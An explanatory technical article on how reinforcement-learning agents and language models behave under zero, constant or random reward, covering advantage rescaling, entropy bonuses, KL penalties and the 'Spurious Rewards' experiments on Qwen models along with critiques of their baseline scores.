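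With zero reward, the one-step advantage is

γ V(s′) − V(s),

which contains nothing but the critic's estimates. Suppose half the advantages in a batch are +0.001 and half are −0.001. Their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 0.001, so after rescaling they become +1 and −1. Errors a million times larger would give the same result. The actor becomes more likely to move towards situations that the critic happens to overrate, and its updates don't shrink as the critic improves. (Programmers usually add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, and this eventually damps the effect.) Clipping limits each round of updates, but many rounds can still add up.

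GRPO avoids this problem on constant reward because it rescales the rewards themselves and uses no critic.

Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, measured the effect of rescaling when reward is nearly constant. They trained a small language model with a critic on 1,460 mathematics problems that the model could already solve, until almost every answer earned a reward of 1. The true advantages should then shrink towards zero. With rescaling, the advantages grew during training, while without it they stayed small and stable. Both versions reached similar training reward, but the one without rescaling did better on a separate mathematics test. Qi and colleagues attribute this to estimation noise that rescaling turns into a large training signal.

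The same thing can happen at the start of training, when an agent has seen little reward. *How to Train PointGoal Navigation Agents on a (Sample and Compute) Budget* (2020) tested this on agents that navigate to a target in simulated buildings. It found that dividing by the standard deviation hurt performance, and that never dividing by less than 1 helped one type of agent. The paper concludes that small standard deviations probably explain the early harm.

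Rescaling is often harmless when reward is plentiful. In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated movement tasks and found that rescaling made little difference. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) reported that it helped on some tasks and hurt on others. None of these experiments removed reward completely, so the size of the effect at zero reward is still inferred from the arithmetic.

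### Policy churn

Some agents, such as deep Q-networks (DQNs), have no separate actor. A DQN estimates a value for each available action and normally picks the action with the highest estimate. When the top two estimates are nearly equal, a tiny change in either can therefore make it pick a different action.

In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022), Schaul, Barreto and colleagues counted these changes in agents learning to play Atari video games. In a typical DQN run, one update changed the preferred action in about 10% of situations. Over the ten million updates of a full training run, that comes to about a million changes per situation. When they asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change 10% of preferred actions, the median answer was 1,000.

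Most of this churn doesn't improve the policy. Late in training on Pong, when the agent's score had stopped changing, each update still changed about 5% of its preferred actions. Schaul and colleagues found much less churn when they replaced the deep network with a linear one. They attribute the churn to noisy updates in a network where each update can affect the agent's choices in every situation. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) adds that in agents with both an actor and a critic, changes in each cause further changes in the other.

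Schaul and colleagues found little evidence that churn comes from the agent switching between actions that do the same thing. Most switches were between actions with different effects, and giving the agent redundant actions hardly changed the rate of switching. Churn fell, however, under a training method that widens the gaps between the estimated values of actions.

A policy's null space is the set of policies that are exactly as good as it is. Under an uninformative reward, this set contains every policy, so churn can't make the agent's policy worse. It is less clear how much churn to expect. The true gaps between actions are all zero, which makes it easy for the agent's preferred action to change, but the training targets also become less noisy as the value estimates approach zero. Schaul and colleagues measured similar churn in games with frequent and infrequent reward, but they did not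 test a game with none.

### The policy an agent starts with

If zero reward leaves a policy unchanged, the agent keeps the behaviour that its initial weights produced. Programmers choose those weights to make training work and seldom consider that they are also choosing a behaviour.

Rao and colleagues compared several standard ways of drawing the initial weights. Under some of them, the untrained agent's actions clustered at the limits of the allowed range. An agent that starts this way tries few of the actions in between. On a task where the agent must swing up a pole on a cart, some of these runs learned nothing. Starting with 10,000 uniformly random actions helped, but did not match the best initialization.

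Andrychowicz and colleagues recommend making the weights in the policy's last layer 100 times smaller than usual. The agent's first actions are then centred on zero and almost independent of what it observes. Smaller last-layer weights alone improved performance on a simulated humanoid by 66%. For an agent that chooses among separate options with a softmax, the same change would make the options nearly equally likely at first. With larger weights, the network can strongly favour one option in one situation and another in the next before it has received any reward.

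### Montezuma's Revenge

Early deep-learning agents earned almost no reward in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge over hundreds of millions of frames. To leave the first room, the player must climb ladders, avoid a creature, pick up a key and go back to open one of two doors. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) reports that after 200 million frames of training, DQN averaged 0.02 points on one version of the game and 0.00 on another. A3C, an actor-critic agent, averaged 0.06 and 0.17.

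These agents kept acting. DQN occasionally moved at random, but random moves rarely add up to a long plan. After 50 million frames, a DQN agent had seen two of the 24 rooms in the first level of Montezuma's Revenge. Bellemare and colleagues gave another agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens, and it saw 15. That bonus is itself an informative reward, so the second result doesn't show what an agent does without one.

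Whether an agent gets any reward can also depend on how it learns. In the same experiments, A3C averaged 0.00 in Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, while DQN averaged about 30. With the bonus, A3C scored nearly as well as DQN.

In *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022) found that training on sparse reward can damage the network itself, which was a problem in Montezuma's Revenge in addition to poor exploration. The network's last hidden layer may come to represent different situations in almost the same way, since it can predict zero everywhere without distinguishing them. If a reward then arrives, the network has difficulty assigning it to the right situation. In a sparse-reward version of Pong, one agent made progress only after its network had recovered the ability to distinguish situations.

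Lyle and colleagues added a penalty that kept some of the network's outputs close to scaled-up versions of their initial values. This substantially improved scores on Montezuma's Revenge, even for an agent that explored only through occasional random moves and scored zero throughout training without the penalty.

The damage can spread to the policy when the actor and critic share most of a network. *No Representation, No Trust* (2024) tested this with PPO on Phoenix, an Atari game with frequent rewards. Sharing helped when the agent received every reward but hurt when each reward had a 90% chance of being hidden.

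## What does an agent do when only an entropy bonus or a KL penalty is left?

Many training methods add an entropy bonus or a KL penalty to the reward. The bonus encourages the agent to spread its choices, so that it doesn't settle on one option before trying the others, and the penalty keeps the agent close to its reference policy. Engineers usually give these terms small weights so that reward still dominates. When every policy earns the same reward, even a term with a tiny weight determines which policy is best.

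For a single choice, the objective with an entropy bonus is

Σ_a π(a) r(a) + λ H(π),

where λ is the weight of the bonus. The policy that maximises it is a softmax of the rewards:

π(a) = exp(r(a)/λ) / Σ_b exp(r(b)/λ).

With λ = 0.1 and rewards of 1 and 0, the agent picks the better option with probability 0.99995. If both rewards are 1, or both are 0, it picks each option half the time for any positive λ.

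The size of λ still affects whether a learner stays near an even split. Without an entropy bonus, a two-armed softmax learner with a constant reward of 1, a learning rate α and no baseline has a logit difference d that wanders without limit. The bonus adds a pull of 2αλ·d·p(1 − p) towards d = 0, where p is the probability of choosing left. If the reward is 0, this pull is the only update, and the agent moves steadily towards an even split. If the reward is 1, the random updates continue as well. When these are approximated as a continuous random walk, the policy stays mostly near an even split only if λ is well above α/2. With α = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, the agent in the long run spends most of its time almost certain to choose one particular option.

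### Two doors

An agent that makes several choices in a row can also count the entropy of its later choices. Let V(s) be the largest total of weighted, discounted entropy it can collect from state s onwards. If the reward is zero and action a always leads from s to the same next state s′, then

V(s) = λ log Σ_a exp(γ V(s′)/λ),

π(a|s) = exp((γ V(s′) − V(s))/λ).

The first line is the soft Bellman equation at zero reward. It follows from the softmax solution above, with the discounted value of the next state in place of the reward. Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration*, note that soft Q-learning and soft actor-critic, two common training methods, use this kind of equation with the reward included.

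Suppose an agent stands before two doors. The first leads to a room with one available action and the second to a room with three. After one action in either room, the episode ends. Let λ = 1 and γ = 1. The value at the end is 0, so the first room is worth log 1 = 0 and the second is worth log 3. The agent therefore takes the second door with probability

exp(log 3) / (exp(0) + exp(log 3)) = 3/4.

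The episode can go in four ways, three of them through the second door, and this policy makes all four equally likely. An agent that counts only the entropy of its current choice takes each door with probability 1/2, because that maximizes the entropy of a choice between two doors. The table compares these policies with one that always takes the second door, assuming that the agent chooses evenly once it is in a room.

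| Probability of second door | Entropy of the choice of door | Expected entropy of the whole episode |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.69 | 1.24 |
| 3/4 | 0.56 | 1.39 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.10 |

The weight λ doesn't affect the probability of choosing the second door. The second room has value λ log 3, and the policy divides this by λ, so λ cancels and a bonus a thousand times smaller still gives 3/4. The probability does depend on the discount factor γ, falling to 0.63 at γ = 0.5 and 1/2 at γ = 0.

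Two agents trained with an "entropy bonus" can behave differently at zero reward, because algorithms apply the bonus differently. Soft actor-critic includes later entropy in the value of an action. Implementations of PPO usually add only the policy's entropy in the situations the agent has visited, so their updates give the agent no credit for reaching a situation with more choices.

### Agents that keep their options open

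In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (2024), Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues studied how agents with the far-sighted objective behave in richer environments. Their "maximum occupancy" agents have no external reward and maximise the discounted entropy of their future actions and, in some experiments, of the states that follow.

In one experiment the agent lived in four connected rooms, each with food in a corner. It could choose from up to nine moves at each step, and each step used one unit of energy. At zero energy it entered an absorbing state, where it could only do nothing. A single available action has zero entropy, so the agent earned no further entropy bonus there. The agent roamed through all four rooms when it had plenty of energy and went to the food with little or no randomness when its energy was low. An agent that moved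 at random died before it had seen much of the space. Another agent, which received a reward for staying alive, spent most of its time near one food source.

In a second experiment, the agent was a mouse chased by a cat. The mouse often led the cat around an obstacle, which left the food unguarded. It circled clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often, whereas an agent rewarded for survival made up to 90% of its circuits clockwise.

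Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues computed both of these policies from a complete model of the environment, so those experiments show which behaviour is optimal but not whether a learner would find it. They also trained a simulated four-legged robot using soft actor-critic with every reward set to zero. An episode ended early if the robot fell or its body rose too high. The robot learned to stay upright and walk around, and it sometimes jumped or spun. In a version with food and limited energy, a robot that started far from the food walked directly to it.

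The survival behaviour depends on how the designer counts actions. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues show this by replacing the entropy in each state with a KL penalty relative to a uniform policy. If |A(s)| is the number of actions available in state s, the agent then collects

H(π(·|s)) − log |A(s)|.

This is at most zero, and a uniform policy reaches zero in every state, including the absorbing one. The agent therefore moves at random and has no reason to avoid death. In their simulation it died very quickly. In the two-door example, the same change removes the second room's advantage, since log 3 − log 3 = 0, so the agent takes each door half the time. If the uniform reference policy has the same number of actions everywhere, even after death, the subtracted amount is constant and the agent avoids death again.

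### Actions, paths and places

The entropy of a path measures how unpredictable a whole episode is. Tiapkin and colleagues prove that a uniform policy maximises it if transitions are deterministic and every state has the same number of actions. In that case, an agent that looks ahead behaves like one that doesn't. The agent has a reason to seek out particular states only if some states lead to more choices than others or, when the objective also counts random outcomes, to more varied outcomes.

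State-visitation entropy measures how evenly an agent spreads its time over states. Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with 15 places on either side, and takes 15 steps. If it chooses left or right at random at each step, all 2¹⁵ paths are equally likely, so path entropy is at its maximum. But it typically finishes about four places from where it started and hardly ever reaches the ends. An agent that tosses a coin once and then walks straight in that direction has only two possible paths, yet over many episodes it visits all 30 places equally often.

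Tiapkin and colleagues ran a similar comparison in a chain of 31 states, where each move had a 10% chance of going the wrong way and an episode lasted 20 steps. The best policy for path entropy moved almost at random. The best policy for visitation entropy spread its visits more evenly over the chain than any other policy they tested.

One can also mix these objectives. Grytskyy, Ramírez-Ruiz and Moreno-Bote (2023), in *A general Markov decision process formalism for action-state entropy-regularized reward maximization*, study an agent whose total reward in each step is

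r(s,a) − λ log π(a|s) − μ log p(s),

where p(s) is the fraction of its time that the agent spends in state s. The second term pays for rare actions and the third for rare states. They prove that if both weights are positive, there is exactly one optimal distribution of visits over states and actions. At zero reward, the two weights therefore determine what the agent does in every state it visits.

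The agent's behaviour changes again when its objective includes the randomness of the environment. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made one of the four rooms noisy, so that every move in it led to a random neighbouring place. As they increased the weight on the entropy of the next state, the agent spent more time in this room. A higher discount factor reduced this effect, because an agent in the noisy room can't reliably get to food.

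### Has entropy become the goal?

A maximum occupancy agent has no external reward, but it is hard to call it indifferent, because it chooses actions that increase entropy just as an ordinary agent chooses actions that earn points in a game. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe entropy as an intrinsic reward, meaning one that depends on the agent's own policy or on the probabilities of the environment's transitions.

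We can measure how strongly the agent prefers the second door by how much extra reward the first must give before the agent chooses evenly between them. With λ = 1, that is log 3, or about 1.10. An agent that valued both doors equally would need no extra reward, so the objection is correct for agents that maximise path entropy. At λ = 0.001 the extra reward needed is only 0.0011. However weak the preference becomes, the agent still goes through the second door three times out of four when the reward is flat.

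The objection is weaker against an agent that counts only the entropy of its current choice. This agent takes both doors equally often and would give up nothing to reach the larger room. It still prefers choosing at random to having a fixed habit, but that preference is about how it chooses and doesn't lead it to seek out any particular state. So flat reward does not by itself make an agent keep its options open.

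### The KL penalty

With a KL penalty of weight β, the objective for a single choice is

Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β Σ_y π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

where π_ref is the reference policy and y can be an action or a language model's whole answer. To find the optimum, define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this for the reward turns the objective into

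β log Z − β Σ_y π(y) log(π(y)/π*(y)).

The first term is the same for every policy. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence of π from π*, which is zero only when π = π*. So the best policy is π*, the reference policy multiplied by exp(reward/β) and rescaled so that its probabilities sum to 1.

If every reward equals c, each reference probability and the normalizing constant Z are multiplied by exp(c/β), so the factor cancels and the optimal policy π* equals the reference policy π_ref. Suppose the reference policy gives answer A a probability of 0.7 and answer B a probability of 0.3, and β is 0.5. A reward of 1 for B alone raises B's optimal probability to 0.76, while a reward of 1 for both answers leaves the probabilities unchanged. Random reward has the same optimum as constant reward if every answer has the same expected reward, although individual updates still move the policy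 around that optimum.

Grytskyy and colleagues point out that a KL penalty with weight β is equivalent to an entropy bonus with weight β plus an extra reward of β log π_ref(a|s). This extra reward is higher for actions that the reference policy takes more often. An agent with a KL penalty and a flat reward therefore has the same objective as an agent with an entropy bonus and an informative reward.

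### Entropy bonuses in language models

A language model's reference policy is normally the model as it was before reinforcement learning. With zero reward, a correctly implemented KL penalty pulls the model back towards that earlier version. An entropy bonus pulls it towards a uniform distribution over its vocabulary, and text sampled from that distribution is almost always nonsense.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning*, measured how far apart these two policies are. Of the 152,064 tokens in the vocabulary of Qwen2.5-7B, fewer than five on average had a probability above one in a million. A uniform policy would give every token a probability of about 6.6 in a million, and its entropy would be log 152,064, or 11.9 nats, per token.

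Spreading probability over nonsense tokens is an efficient way to raise entropy. Suppose a model is certain of its next token and then moves 1% of the probability elsewhere. The entropy rises to 0.056 nats if all of that 1% goes to one sensible alternative, and to 0.175 nats if the model spreads it evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. Spreading it evenly would put about ten random tokens into a 1,000-token answer, and the model would have to continue from each of them.

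A bonus can produce this failure even when the reward is informative. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics with an entropy weight of 0.005. At step 40 its entropy exploded. In the example they examined, its distribution over the first token was nearly uniform, and most of its output was meaningless. A weight of 0.001 did not cause this explosion. Hu and colleagues likewise found that a weight of 0.05 could drive a model to the uniform distribution. These weights are not directly comparable, because Jiang and colleagues average the bonus over the tokens of an answer and Hu and colleagues sum it. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, a weight of 0.005 gives a uniform policy a bonus of 0.06 if averaged and 60 if summed, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

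None of these runs used a flat reward, so the effect of zero reward has to be inferred, but the inference is fairly safe. An ordinary reward counteracts the entropy bonus because nonsense scores lower. At zero reward nothing counteracts the bonus, so even the weight of 0.001 would favour the uniform policy. The same condition can arise under an ordinary reward once a model's entropy has exploded. If all its answers are nonsense, every answer in a GRPO group gets a reward of 0, all the advantages are 0, and only the bonus still updates the model.

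It is harder to say how quickly a model would get there. Hu and colleagues argue that the bonus puts most of its pressure on unlikely tokens, and that this pressure grows with vocabulary size and answer length. They acknowledge that their measure leaves out the effect of the softmax, which makes the bonus's update to a token's logit proportional to the token's probability. The logit of a token with a probability of one in a million therefore hardly changes at first. This makes their argument stronger on where the bonus leads than on how fast a model gets there.

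Engineers add the bonus because entropy usually falls during RLVR, partly through clipping, and a model that keeps giving the same answer stops discovering better ones. The benefit has been small. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, average accuracy across five mathematics benchmarks was 44.2% without a bonus and 44.5% with one. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (Shen, 2025) also reports little gain. In its experiments with a constant bonus weight, entropy was stable at first but fluctuated wildly after about step 200.

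Shen attributes the weak results to the number of useless options. In an artificial task with 100,000 actions, the bonus helped when 10 or 15 of them were optimal, but not when only one or five were. In *What Broke & Why*, an engineer's record of training runs on one or a few GPUs, Verma (2026) reports that entropy collapsed in the first version of an agent trained to use a search tool and exploded in the next two. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), an overview of the field, warns that the bonus fails to prevent collapse if its weight is too small and adds too much randomness if its weight is too large. It also notes strong results both with and without a bonus.

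Several newer methods use the model's own probabilities to limit which tokens the bonus can favour. Shen computes entropy only over the model's more likely tokens and adjusts the bonus's weight during training. Jiang and colleagues restrict the bonus to likely tokens, apply it only at positions where the model is most uncertain, and aim for the model's initial entropy instead of the maximum. This reached 46.1% on the same five benchmarks. At zero reward, such a bonus would no longer favour a uniform distribution over the whole vocabulary, but the pretrained prior would still determine which tokens count as likely at the start.

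### Both terms together

If a trainer uses both an entropy bonus and a KL penalty, a flat reward gives a compromise. For a single token, the best policy is proportional to

π_ref(a)^(β/(β+λ)).

This is the same as sampling from the reference model at a temperature of 1 + λ/β, where a higher temperature makes the distribution more even. The ratio of the weights matters a great deal when the vocabulary is large. Suppose the reference model gives almost all its probability to one token and 10⁻⁸ to each of 150,000 others. If λ is a tenth of β, the unlikely tokens together get about 0.8% of the probability. If λ equals β, they get about 94%.

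These results assume that the code applies the penalty correctly. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found errors in how several open-source projects and papers do this. A common mistake is to estimate the KL divergence from sampled answers and then differentiate the estimate as if it were the divergence. The simplest estimate for an answer y is log π(y) − log π_ref(y), and its gradient is ∇ log π(y). When the samples come from the current policy, this gradient averages to zero, for the same reason that a baseline adds nothing to the average update. The penalty adds noise but, on average, doesn't pull the policy towards the reference policy. Tang and Munos also found implementations that ignore how earlier tokens affect later ones, and so compute at best part of the intended gradient.

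## What happened when language models were trained on constant or random reward?

Entropy bonuses and KL penalties can change a language model even when its reward favours no policy. Shao and colleagues left both out of their experiments, so any change in their models came from how GRPO handled the rewards.

### When every answer scores the same

Equal rewards cancel within a group, so a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a question it always gets right or always gets wrong. Some training methods discard these questions to save computing time.

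A model that gets every question wrong therefore cannot start learning. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, created this situation with an artificial task. The model receives a list of connections between numbered points. The points form a star with ten branches, each ten points long, and the model must write out the path from the centre to a given end point. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never did this correctly, so every reward was 0.

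Prakash and Buvanesh tried a plain variant of GRPO and three more elaborate methods, and the success rate stayed at zero under all four. Two of the methods, VinePPO and Rewarding Progress, credit individual reasoning steps. They sample continuations from before and after a step, and credit the step if more of the continuations from after it succeed. When no continuation succeeds, every step gets zero credit.

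Rewarding Progress can use a second model to write the continuations. Prakash and Buvanesh tried two such models, which solved the task about 65% and 85% of the time. Between 50% and 60% of the steps then got non-zero credit, but the model in training still never succeeded, and it often started repeating words or characters. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the second model's policy was too different from the policy of the model in training.

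The last method, Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning, aims for at least one correct answer in N attempts. It penalises wrong answers more heavily when the failure rate is close to 1. On a smaller star, and with a weak KL penalty, the resulting large updates made the model repeat the same characters while its success rate stayed at zero. So a model that never succeeds can still change a great deal if its learning rule, unlike GRPO's, doesn't cancel equal rewards.

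Easier data got learning started. When half of the training graphs had five branches of five points, the plain variant of GRPO learned to solve the large graphs as well. The model gave both right and wrong answers on the smaller graphs, so GRPO could learn from the differences in reward. The search procedure that GRPO reinforced also worked on the large graphs, so the model began to earn rewards on those too.

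Some easy tasks did not help. On stars with two branches of five points, the model often learned to check two branches and then answer, which fails on a star with ten branches. On stars with five branches of two points, it learned to look up the answer in the list of connections without searching. In both cases the average reward levelled off near 0.5, as expected if the model solved the easy half of the data and none of the hard half. These results come from one small model and one kind of puzzle, though the arithmetic behind the zero updates applies to any model.

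### A reward decided by coin toss

Shao and colleagues ran their main experiments on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2024 after extra training on mathematics. At every training step, they sampled 16 answers to each of 64 questions from DeepScaleR, a collection of mathematics problems. Under random reward, each of these 1,024 answers earned 1 or 0 with equal probability, whatever it contained. Over 300 steps, the model received about 307,000 of these random rewards.

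For comparison, they trained the same model with rewards based on correct answers, majority-vote labels and wrong labels, and with a format reward for any response containing a boxed expression. The main test was MATH-500, a standard set of 500 math problems. The model got 49.4% right before training. The table gives the results from the June 2025 version of the paper.

| Reward | Accuracy at step 150 | Accuracy at step 300 | Gain in points after 300 steps |
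|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 78.2% | 78.5% | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | 76.4% | 76.5% | 27.1 |
| Wrong answers | 73.6% | 73.5% | 24.1 |
| Random | 65.0% | 70.8% | 21.4 |
| Format only | 71.4% | 63.2% | 13.8 |

Random reward took effect more slowly than the other rewards. It was behind the format reward at step 150 but ahead by step 300, so which of the two does better depends on when training stops.

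The ranking of the rewards also changed between versions of the results. Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote the paper, gave one set of figures in his May 2025 Interconnects newsletter post, *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*. He listed gains of 15.8 points for random reward, 19.8 for format, 21.2 for wrong answers, 23.2 for majority vote and 24.6 for correct answers. In the version accepted at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Shao and colleagues kept 21.4 for random reward and 29.1 for correct answers. Every version shows a large gain from random reward, but differences of a few points between the uninformed rewards mean little.

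Shao and colleagues repeated the random-reward run with several random seeds under standard GRPO settings, and accuracy rose consistently. They also tested the trained models on problems from two American school competitions, the AMC and the harder AIME. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose by 10.2 points with random reward, 10.2 with reward for wrong answers, 10.3 with reward for format and 15.3 with reward for correct answers. The test has 30 questions, so ten points amount to three questions. The June text also reports improvement on the AMC, but the gains it lists are identical to those for MATH-500, which is probably a mistake.

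On AIME 2025, rewarding correct answers still had a clear advantage, but the other rewards changed the score by only −0.4 to +4.5 points. The competition took place after the models were released, so none of them could have seen its questions in training.

### Changing the odds

Shao and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards given with probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.001, instead of the 0.5 of a fair coin. In each case, accuracy on MATH-500 fluctuated at first, then rose by 15 to 20 points and stayed high. The probability affected how soon accuracy rose but had little effect on its final level. A probability of 0 left the model unchanged.

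A reward given with probability 0.001 is almost always 0, but it differs from a constant reward because GRPO's rescaling turns very rare rewards into a few large updates instead of many small ones. With 1,024 answers per step, about one answer per step earned a reward on average. Nearly all groups therefore had equal rewards and produced no update. But in a group of 16 with a single reward, the rewarded answer gets an advantage of +3.87 and each of the others gets −0.26.

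The early wandering in accuracy looks like drift, but what follows is harder to attribute to it. Drift should raise accuracy in some runs and lower it in others, and it doesn't explain why accuracy stays high once it has risen. Shao and colleagues attribute the consistent rise to clipping.

### Results from other models

Random reward helped few of the other models that Shao and colleagues tested. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a smaller sibling of the main model, began to improve on MATH-500 only after about 100 steps, and it gained 4.9 points on the AMC. The general-purpose models Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B improved clearly with every reward except the random one. Rewards for wrong answers and for format therefore worked across the Qwen family, but the large gain from random reward occurred mainly in the models with extra mathematical training. Many summaries omit this distinction and say that "spurious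 rewards" work on Qwen models.

Outside the Qwen family, Shao and colleagues tested OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Llama 3, from Meta. Two versions of OLMo 2 started at 9.0% and 21.4% on MATH-500. They improved substantially when rewarded for correct answers and stayed roughly flat with spurious rewards. The Llama models had three or eight billion parameters, and those tuned to follow instructions started at 36.8%. With spurious rewards, they improved very little or got worse.

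Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been through reinforcement learning, barely improved with any reward, even when the reward was for correct answers. Shao and colleagues suggest that the earlier training had produced the available gains.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* replicates many of these results with the same setup. Random reward noticeably raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, had little effect on its Instruct version, and eventually lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct.

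However, Chen and colleagues trained models with 7, 8 and 32 billion parameters and found gains from random reward in Llama and QwQ models as well. The Llama result is better evidence that the effect extends to other model families, because QwQ also comes from Alibaba's Qwen team.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that the effect of random reward also depends on the algorithm. With two simpler methods, RLOO and REBEL, random reward left performance flat, while correct reward improved it. With PPO and GRPO, random reward could raise or lower performance considerably.

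Mao and colleagues tested copies of OLMo 2 from many points in its development, using synthetic arithmetic problems. Copies from early in pretraining hardly improved even when rewarded for correct answers. Later copies improved with that reward, but only weakly with random reward. Some random-reward runs began to reach high accuracy when they started from copies saved during mid-training, a stage that adds selected and task-focused data.

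Gains from random reward can vary widely between runs. In one set of 16 random-reward runs, Mao and colleagues started from a mid-training checkpoint with 13.5% accuracy and used answers sampled in advance. The best run reached 80.0%, but the mean gain was only 4.5 points because the other 15 runs gained less than half a point each on average. In their comparison of model families, Shao and colleagues show one training curve for each combination of model and reward. If OLMo's gains are this uneven, a single run would usually produce a flat curve, even if another run would show a large gain.

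*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards in RLVR, describes the disagreement as unresolved, partly because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models. The largest model in these comparisons has 32 billion parameters, and most of the models date from 2024, with a few from 2025. The experiments therefore give little direct evidence about how the much larger models of late 2026 would respond.

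### Was the starting score too low?

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argued that the starting scores were too low in most of seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including *Spurious Rewards*, which made the gains from training look too large. They compared the papers' figures with official results from the Qwen team and with standardised evaluations by other researchers. In quite a few cases, the score after training was lower than the properly measured score before training.

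They list several ways to raise a model's score without training it. An evaluator can use a suitable prompt, show the model a few worked examples, choose the recommended sampling temperature, allow longer answers, or improve the program that extracts the final answer. If reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model to cope with a poor test set-up, fixing the set-up gives the same improvement without training.

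Qwen2.5-Math-7B has a standardised starting score of 64.3% on MATH-500, compared with 49.4% in *Spurious Rewards*. Two other reinforcement learning papers report starting scores of 63.6% and 64.8%. Measured from 64.3%, the gain from random reward falls from 21.4 points to 6.5, and the gain from rewarding correct answers falls from 29.1 points to 14.2.

That subtraction is valid only if a better evaluation would raise the starting score alone. If it also added 15 points to the trained model's score, the gain would stay the same. Settling this requires evaluating the model with the better prompt both before and after training.

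*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, which the Spurious Rewards team published alongside the June 2025 version of their paper, reports that the results hold across several prompts. In the paper itself, Shao and colleagues describe training and testing the model with five prompts. The default prompt is an instruction to reason step by step and put the answer in a box. Another only introduces the question as a math problem, and two come from other research projects, SimpleRL-Zoo and Sober.

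The fifth prompt is a paragraph of "lorem ipsum", meaningless pseudo-Latin filler text, followed by the question. Without any training, this prompt raised accuracy by 19.4 points, from 49.4% to 68.8%. The last two columns of the table show the final scores that Shao and colleagues obtained with the default prompt, minus each starting score.

| Prompt | Accuracy before training | Answers the checker could read | Points below 70.8% (random reward) | Points below 78.5% (correct answers) |
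|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen default | 49.4% | 78.9% | 21.4 | 29.1 |
| "Math Problem" | 55.8% | 72.1% | 15.0 | 22.7 |
| Sober | 61.6% | 93.1% | 9.2 | 16.9 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 63.2% | 85.4% | 7.6 | 15.3 |
| Placeholder text | 68.8% | 84.1% | 2.0 | 9.7 |

Shao and colleagues found that training with the default, "Math Problem" and SimpleRL-Zoo prompts led to similar final performance. Training therefore adds less when the prompt is better, because a prompt can also produce much of what training adds. This supports Chandak and colleagues on the main point. It also makes the results "robust" only in a limited sense, since accuracy rises under several prompts but by quite different amounts.

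Answer format explains only part of the difference between prompts. With the default prompt, the checker could not read about a fifth of the answers. If it counted all unreadable answers as wrong, about 63% of the readable ones were correct, compared with about 82% for the meaningless placeholder text. So the placeholder text made slightly more answers readable and also made the readable answers more accurate. The Sober prompt produced the most readable answers but only the third-highest accuracy.

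*Reasoning or Memorization?* also concludes that the starting accuracy was probably an underestimate, and identifies another likely cause. Chat models receive each question inside a template, a fixed set of markers that separates instructions, questions and replies. Applying the official template sharply lowered the scores of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had not yet been trained for conversation. Part of the gain from reinforcement learning may therefore come from the model adapting to the template.

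This result is weak evidence that pseudo-Latin itself helps. Shao and colleagues note that other randomly chosen prompts did not always help, and they do not explain why this one did. The result does show how unstable the model's score was before any training, since switching between two prompts changed it by 19.4 points, almost as much as the 21.4 points gained from random reward.

### How much of the gain survives

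The full 21.4-point gain is still a valid measure of how much training changed the model's behaviour under one fixed prompt. Both scores come from the same test set-up, several seeds gave consistent improvement, and a reward probability of 0 produced no change. A poor prompt can explain why the model had so much room to improve, but not why training on random reward improved its answers.

The improvement in mathematics was much smaller than the full gain in score. Random reward added roughly 6 to 9 points over the standardised starting score or the scores with the two prompts from other projects. It added only about 2 points over the score with the placeholder prompt, which is no more than the sampling error of a 500-question test. These estimates assume that the final score would be about the same under every prompt, which Shao and colleagues report for only three of the five. They also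 write in their final abstract that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

The choice of starting score also affects how random reward compares with rewarding correct answers. Random reward achieved 74% of the gain from correct answers when measured from 49.4%, which is why the paper could describe it as nearly matching them, but 46% when measured from 64.3%. The final scores were 7.7 points apart, whichever starting score is used.

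## How can random reward move a model in a consistent direction?

Random reward can move a policy in a consistent direction if the learning rule is biased, meaning that it treats rewards and penalties unequally, so its average update isn't zero. Without this bias, the policy can still drift, but in no preferred direction.

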